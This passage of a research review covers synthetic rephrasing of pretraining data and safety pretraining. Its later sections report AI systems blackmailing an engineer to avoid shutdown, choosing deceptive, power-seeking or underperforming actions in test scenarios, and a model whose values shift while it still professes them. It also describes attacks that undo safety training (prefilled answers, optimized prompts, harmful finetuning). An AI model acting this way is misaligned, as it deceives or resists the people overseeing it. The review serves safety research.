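| Half of C4 plus rephrasings | 49.4 | 45.5 |

Doubling the real text hardly helped, while adding rephrasings raised scores by about two points. On specialized knowledge, training with rephrasings did not produce a better model than TinyLlama, an outside model trained on far more text. Maini and colleagues concluded that synthetic data speeds up learning but cannot supply new knowledge.

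They reported an overall speed-up of about three times. Perplexity on the Pile also improved, by more than 10% according to the abstract but about 50% according to the body of the paper. The new models did slightly worse on C4 itself, as one would expect with half of their training text in another style.

The team attributed the gains to rephrased text being cleaner than raw web text and closer in style to the questions that models are later asked. Swapping in synonyms or deleting random words did much worse than rephrasing, so variety alone was not enough. No single style was best for every kind of text. If a developer could pick the best style for each domain, perplexity would improve by 16%.

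The gain could also come from knowledge that Mistral-7B added while rewriting. The team compared 1,000 passages with their rewrites, using a model that scores similarity of meaning. The rewrites were closer to their originals than the first half of a passage was to the whole. This shows that the rewrites stayed on topic, but correcting a single fact would barely change the score. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where accuracy rose from 34% to 41%, and to 44% with rephrased text alone. This is a sign that Mistral-7B corrected some misconceptions, as the team suggests. Without TruthfulQA, the lead over half of C4 on the general tests shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.4, so such corrections are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

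The speed-up also doesn't count the compute used for rewriting. The team estimated that rewriting 85 billion tokens takes about 25,000 GPU-hours, while training one 1.3-billion-parameter model takes 6,000, though the training speed they report implies nearly 11,000. They argued that a developer only has to do the rewriting once and can train many models on the result, and that a rewriting model with 1.8 billion parameters worked about as well with a third of the compute.

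### BeyondWeb

WRAP was demonstrated on small models, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) tested rephrased text on models of up to eight billion parameters. The paper is by the DatologyAI team, with core research by Maini and Vineeth Dorna. Each training mix was 60% ordinary web text from RedPajama, a lightly curated public corpus, and 40% synthetic text. BeyondWeb's synthetic text was compared with WRAP's question-and-answer style, Cosmopedia (textbooks, blog posts and stories that a model wrote from prompts) and the best part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC (selected web pages rephrased in several formats). The scores are average accuracy, in percent, on 14 public benchmarks.

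| Synthetic part | 1B model, 1 trillion tokens | 3B model, 180 billion | 8B model, 180 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RedPajama only) | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| WRAP | 52.5 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-CC subset | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

An eight-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the performance of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a speed-up of 7.7 times. The speed-up over Nemotron-CC was 2.7 times. Both figures are based on training tokens and exclude the compute used for rewriting.

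The comparison was not quite even. BeyondWeb's source text was a high-quality subset that DatologyAI selected with its own methods, whereas the WRAP baseline rephrased plain RedPajama. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, so the largest run had to repeat it roughly 15 times. The team regards this as a weakness of generating text from scratch, because producing enough of it is expensive.

The paper's smaller experiments may be more useful to other developers than its headline result. They used one-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens. The baseline, trained on two passes over good web text, scored 45.5%. Rephrasing good web text raised the score to 49.2%, and rephrasing poor web text raised it to 48.6%. Simply summarizing the text scored almost as high as Cosmopedia, with both at about 47%, so part of the benefit seems to come from packing more information into each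 token.

Rewriting models from four different developers gave similar results, between 48.9% and 49.9%, and the model with the lowest benchmark scores of its own produced the best training data. Results rose from 47.3% with a one-billion-parameter rewriter to 48.8% with three billion parameters, but only to 49.2% with eight billion.

The results on style complicate WRAP's explanation. Conversation makes up only about 3% of web text, but raising natural conversation to half of the corpus added 0.9 points, and nearly all of that gain came by the time the share reached 20%. Variety mattered more in long runs, where the advantage of a single format levelled off while BeyondWeb's advantage kept growing.

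### Tests and uses elsewhere

In the largest outside test, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta and Virginia Tech trained more than 1,000 models of up to three billion parameters. At large data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster, and training on model-written textbooks alone was clearly worse. The best share of rephrased text was around 30%, and generators larger than about eight billion parameters did not reliably produce better data.

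This supports WRAP's central idea and its case for keeping real text. However, the natural text was unfiltered, which made it an easy baseline to beat, and the fitted curves suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic data. Kang and colleagues also cite a report that models given WRAP's data in continued pretraining soon stopped improving.

*RePro* (2025) answers the objection about computation, at least for its own rephrasing method, which needs up to 2.9 times less computing time than WRAP. It compares a model trained with rephrased text to one trained for four passes on the best 28.8 billion tokens of natural text, which took as much computation as rephrasing and pretraining together. The model trained with rephrased text still did better in all five categories of tasks.

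Rephrasing has spread quickly. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported using it or gaining from it. DatologyAI also uses it for customers. According to *Eating the Rainbow*, its introduction for general readers, the company combined more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion web tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models, and rephrased legal documents for Thomson Reuters, whose model gained five points on legal benchmarks.

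### Model collapse and the supply of text

Developers want synthetic text partly because they expect to run out of human-written text. Communications of the ACM (2025) reported that the research institute Epoch AI has predicted this will happen between 2026 and 2032. But training on model output carries a risk called model collapse. A model reproduces common patterns better than rare ones and adds errors. If each model is trained on the previous one's output, each generation can drift further from reality and lose variety.

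*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) studied this in image generators. It trained a model on images that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but the model sometimes drew two squares. Such models blend neighbouring kinds of example and so produce things that never occur in the data, which may also explain why image generators draw hands with six fingers.

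They then trained each new model only on its predecessor's output. About 5% of the first model's shape images were impossible, and the share grew exponentially. In another experiment, the data formed 25 separate clusters, which had almost merged into one by the 20th generation. A sample was more likely to be impossible if the model's prediction of the final result kept changing in the last steps of producing it. Filtering out such samples before each round of training slowed the decline. The experiments used simple datasets and added no fresh real data, so they show how errors compound but not how fast a language model would decline.

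A model that rephrases a web page takes its facts and topic from the page, so the variety of the web largely carries over, whereas a model that writes a textbook freely has only its own knowledge to draw on, with its gaps and mistakes. WRAP also kept the original text in the training mix and used one round of rewriting rather than a long chain. *Collapse or Thrive*, presented at ICML in 2025, supports the view that developers can contain model collapse by managing how they use real and synthetic data, and that the danger comes from replacing all the real data.

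Maini's recorded views here come mostly from co-authored work. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) cites a 2023 piece he wrote alone when questioning whether earlier synthetic datasets worked because of their quality or because their makers had picked convenient topics. It presents rephrasing as a way to limit the loss of diversity, but leaves the question of whether paraphrasing models themselves reduce diversity to future work. *BeyondWeb* adds that synthetic text contains hidden repetition, from the model and its prompts, that nobody yet knows how to measure. DatologyAI's introduction for general readers is less careful, claiming that with rephrasing the drift "never gets started".

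Kang and colleagues saw no decline from training on rephrased text, while mixtures with model-written textbooks showed patterns that theories of model collapse predict. They tested only one round of training. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, found that language models got worse as the share of synthetic data rose. Researchers have still done little to test what happens when models rephrase web pages that earlier models wrote.

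BeyondWeb argues that well-made synthetic data can overcome the "data wall", the point where more web text stops helping. Its model scored 50.4%, against 46.2% for one trained on 20 billion tokens of natural text without repetition. However, the 20-billion-token limit was set for the experiment, and the rewriting models had learned from far more text. If rephrasing adds no new knowledge, as the 2024 paper holds, it extends the supply of natural text but does not replace it.

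### Judging a seller's results

The BeyondWeb paper states that DatologyAI's curation platform "serves as our product". It describes the rewriting strategies in general terms, and the company has not released everything needed to reproduce the results. *Rephrasing the Web*, by contrast, includes its prompts and uses a public corpus and an open model.

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) discuss conflicts of interest at companies that sell training data to model developers and also rank those developers' models on hidden tests. Their main example is Scale AI, which evaluated OpenAI's and Cohere's models while both companies were its customers, though they say they see no resulting bias in its current rankings.

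They simulated the milder risk that a company's staff simply prefer answers like their own. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the staff of two companies, and each answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers finetuned one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge both copies on 805 queries. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, and Claude chose its own 61% of the time. The paper reports bias scores of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both scores come from the same 93-vote difference between the two judges. The experiment therefore shows that the judges have different preferences, but not how biased each one is.

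Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties, and that organizations that help train models not evaluate them. They do not discuss companies like DatologyAI that test their own data product on public benchmarks, and they mention DatologyAI only as Maini's affiliation. But their warning that curators can make a model look more capable than it is by shaping training data to fit the format of public tests does apply to such companies. Rewriting web pages as questions and answers comes close to this, and *Rephrasing the Web* attributes part of its gains to that match in style. The practice can be legitimate, since people do ask chatbots questions, but it makes benchmark gains a poor measure of how much more a model knows.

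Kang and colleagues, using their own data and a measure based on ordinary text, also found that a moderate share of rephrased text speeds up pretraining. However, only DatologyAI has reported BeyondWeb's lead over Nemotron-CC. To confirm that lead, an outside group would have to rephrase the same source documents with both methods and count the compute used for rewriting.

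## Building safety into pretraining data

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) say in *Safety Pretraining* that rewriting web pages can also make a model safer. Maini, Sachin Goyal and Dylan Sam contributed equally to the paper, and the NeurIPS 2025 version lists seven more authors, including Kolter and Lipton.

Developers usually rely on post-training to make a model safe. Maini and colleagues argue that this suppresses harmful behaviour without removing it, which they sum up in the slogan "alignment is not unlearning". An adversarial prompt can bring the behaviour back, and so can finetuning on harmless data. Because unlearning is so unreliable, they want developers to deal with harmful material before a model learns from it. They still post-train their own models, but object to relying on post-training alone.

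Maini (2025) made the same argument in *Rethinking LLM Alignment*, the abstract of a talk at Stanford. He called for "natively safe models" instead of "patches of alignment added on top of a harmful model", and presented this as a lesson from his research on memorization and unlearning.

### From harmful web pages to moral lessons

The method has six steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini scores a sample of web text for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5. A small classifier learns from these scores, and a language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, scores text using the same instructions. Each document gets the higher of the two models' scores.
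2. Llama-3.1-8B rewrites harmful text so that it explains the context and the harm. In one example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation between a child and a parent about the picture. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has 100 billion tokens.
3. The worst text, with scores of 4 or 5, becomes dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. This dataset is RefuseWeb.
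4. Llama-3.1-8B turns those dialogues into articles that explain the ethics of the matter. They form the Moral Education dataset.
5. In unsafe text, the team inserts a special token, the harmfulness tag, at random positions amounting to 5% of the text's length. The tag never appears in safe text, so the model learns to predict it around harmful content.
6. While the finished model writes, a procedure called SafeBeam estimates how likely each candidate continuation is to produce the tag next. It drops the half with the highest probabilities.

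Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house, and the model has four candidates for the first word of its reply. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Candidate | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag comes next |
|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| "Use" | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| "Why" | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Ordinary decoding would most often choose "First". SafeBeam drops "First" and "Use", then chooses "Sorry" because it is the more likely of the two left. The real procedure keeps several partial replies and repeats the check at every token. It always drops half of the candidates, even if all of them are harmless, so it can discard the best wording of a harmless reply.

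The scoring also makes mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B, which the team tried as a scorer, gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses because of supposed self-harm and radiation exposure. Taking the higher of two scores catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. These false alarms do less damage than in ordinary filtering, because the method rewrites most flagged text and keeps its facts. The method therefore changes how a model responds to harmful subjects without making it ignorant of them.

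### What each step added

The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, using the data and settings of SmolLM2, a series of small open models. They post-trained every model on data that included examples of refusals. They then finetuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which it complied.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after benign finetuning |
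|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags and SafeBeam | about 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues describe all the models' attack success rates before finetuning on mathematics as near zero, but they also report that finetuning nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, which implies a starting rate of about 10%. The abstract reports the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% without mentioning finetuning, so a reader could mistake 38.8% for the normal rate of a post-trained model.

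Training only on the safest text made the model less safe than training on everything. According to the authors, this is because a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. They credit moral education with the largest gain, but it added 5.1 points, the smallest of the four improvements. The largest, 11.6 points, came from tags and SafeBeam together, which change how the model generates text as well as what it learned.

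The models already differed before post-training. When the team gave the base models the opening of a harmful text to complete, the standard one complied 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%.

The team also tried adding the tag only in finetuning, to a model with standard pretraining. After finetuning on GSM8K, that model's attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% for the full method. But that model apparently also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of tagging early.

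General ability hardly changed. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.8% with raw data and 42.9% with rewritten text, refusals and moral education, though the results table omits the version with tags. The authors contradict themselves on over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests. They concede a modest loss of helpfulness in the introduction, but they found no loss when they tested 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

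### When to start

Five of the ten authors then studied when to introduce the interventions. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same kind on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the interventions at the start of pretraining for one model, after 20% for another and after 60% for a third. The second and third models were trained only on safe text until then, and a fourth was trained only on safe text throughout. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

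| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After finetuning on GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |
| Prompts optimized to break the model | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, the base model that saw only safe text was the least safe of the four, which matches the earlier result on filtering. The case for a late start is weaker after finetuning. The abstract favours starting at 20% to 60%, but the caption of the relevant figure recommends 0% or 20%.

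Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a grasp of language and general facts. SafeBeam, however, needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, which longer training strengthens. As evidence, they found that a simple classifier using the model's internal activations separated safe from harmful text best when the tags were present from the start.

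Starting later also reduces the total amount of safety data, so the experiment varies both amount and timing. The authors respond that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer. The study may also explain the contradiction over helpfulness, because earlier interventions led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests with SafeBeam but slightly fewer with ordinary decoding.

### Does filtering help or hurt?

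The finding that filtering alone raises risk seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They removed documents related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The stricter of their two filters removed 8% to 9% of the corpus. The models did much worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated subjects. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times more than earlier safeguards had withstood. Finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

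O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model knows certain facts, while Maini and colleagues tested whether it complies with harmful requests. A model can agree to help and then give useless instructions, or know the answer and refuse. O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that a filter can keep out precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, but a model needs no special knowledge to be toxic or compliant.

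To check this, they attacked two of Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one with standard pretraining and one pretrained on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to finetuning on harmful examples, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that began with several examples of compliance. The results fit their explanation, though they caution that findings from such small models may not hold for large ones.

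*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) offers further support. Models with 10% toxic text in their pretraining data were easier to detoxify afterwards than models pretrained on clean data. Without detoxification, more toxic text made a model more toxic.

But filtering can also change a model's tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from a pretraining corpus. In written scenarios, the resulting base model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on the full corpus. So the effect of a filter may depend on whether the removed text mainly gives the model bad behavior to imitate or helps it recognize such behavior.

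The evidence supports filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also tried this in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the model kept its useful abilities. Filtering is not enough by itself, because O'Brien's filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Developers would also need to teach the model to refuse.

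### Stronger attacks on the finished model

Maini's team released SafeLM, a model that the project page presents as safe even before post-training. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that it refused nearly all direct requests after post-training. It did much worse when they wrote the first words of a compliant answer for it or optimized a prompt to break it. After finetuning on harmful examples, SafeLM and an ordinary post-trained model both had attack success rates above 75%. With SafeBeam, SafeLM's rate was still above 60%.

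They think part of the problem is that models can work out harmful answers from safe text. To show this, they invented a medical world and trained small models on which drugs lead to which outcomes. One model never saw text that named a drug as a way to cause a harmful outcome, but it could often name one by reversing what it had learned. Attacks on this model succeeded 30.6% of the time when the attacker supplied the start of the answer, and 43.2% of the time after benign finetuning. Rewriting the harmful text as warnings raised these rates to 43.0% and 62.0%, though the rewrites followed a template and were much cruder than Maini's. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

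Li and colleagues' own method inserts a verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after every passage of about 100 words in the pretraining text. The model learns to write these verdicts as it generates text and to stop after an "Unsafe". Maini's tags sit at random positions, so a tag can come before the harmful content it is supposed to mark. Li and colleagues also say the tags are much less effective without SafeBeam. In the invented world, the verdicts cut the two attack success rates to 7.6% and 2.2% without reducing accuracy. On real web text, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with verdicts beat SafeLM under every attack. The two models also differ in their other training data, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from the verdicts.

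The protection also depends on a company controlling the finetuning and the format of the prompts. When Li and colleagues removed that control, the attack success rate rose from 0% to about 21% after benign finetuning, and from 7% to nearly 80% after harmful finetuning. Anyone who can download the model could therefore undo most of its safety training.

### Larger models, deception and agents

Maini and colleagues tested small models on single requests. They did not examine whether the models would deceive their developers or how they would act as agents on long tasks.

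Tice and colleagues come closer to answering the first question. They tested models on 4,174 scenarios involving deception, power seeking and deliberate underperformance, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. When they pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with about 1% of the data made up of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On scenarios for which they had written no such documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the difference remained after post-training. With a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training achieved most of the benefit. However, the models only had to pick between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

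Anthropic has applied related techniques, described in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The team trained models on documents about the written principles that Anthropic sets for Claude, and on stories in which AI systems behave admirably. They tested the models as agents in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, although the team tested this only with tasks aimed at harmlessness.

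The LessWrong post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* links this work to Maini's paper, but a commenter objected that Anthropic had not changed how it trains the base model. Anthropic adds the documents after pretraining, in a stage that researchers often call mid-training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) likewise puts safety examples between pretraining and post-training. This takes much less compute than repeating pretraining, but it leaves the harmful text in the original corpus, which Maini and colleagues wanted to deal with first.

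Mid-training can also be fragile in larger models. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained one on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules instead of maximizing profit. They then finetuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit pointed to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the finetuning examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, that figure dropped to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

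Maini and colleagues finetuned only on school mathematics, which contains no examples of complying with harmful requests. Their low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a customer finetuned on a dataset with a few such examples.
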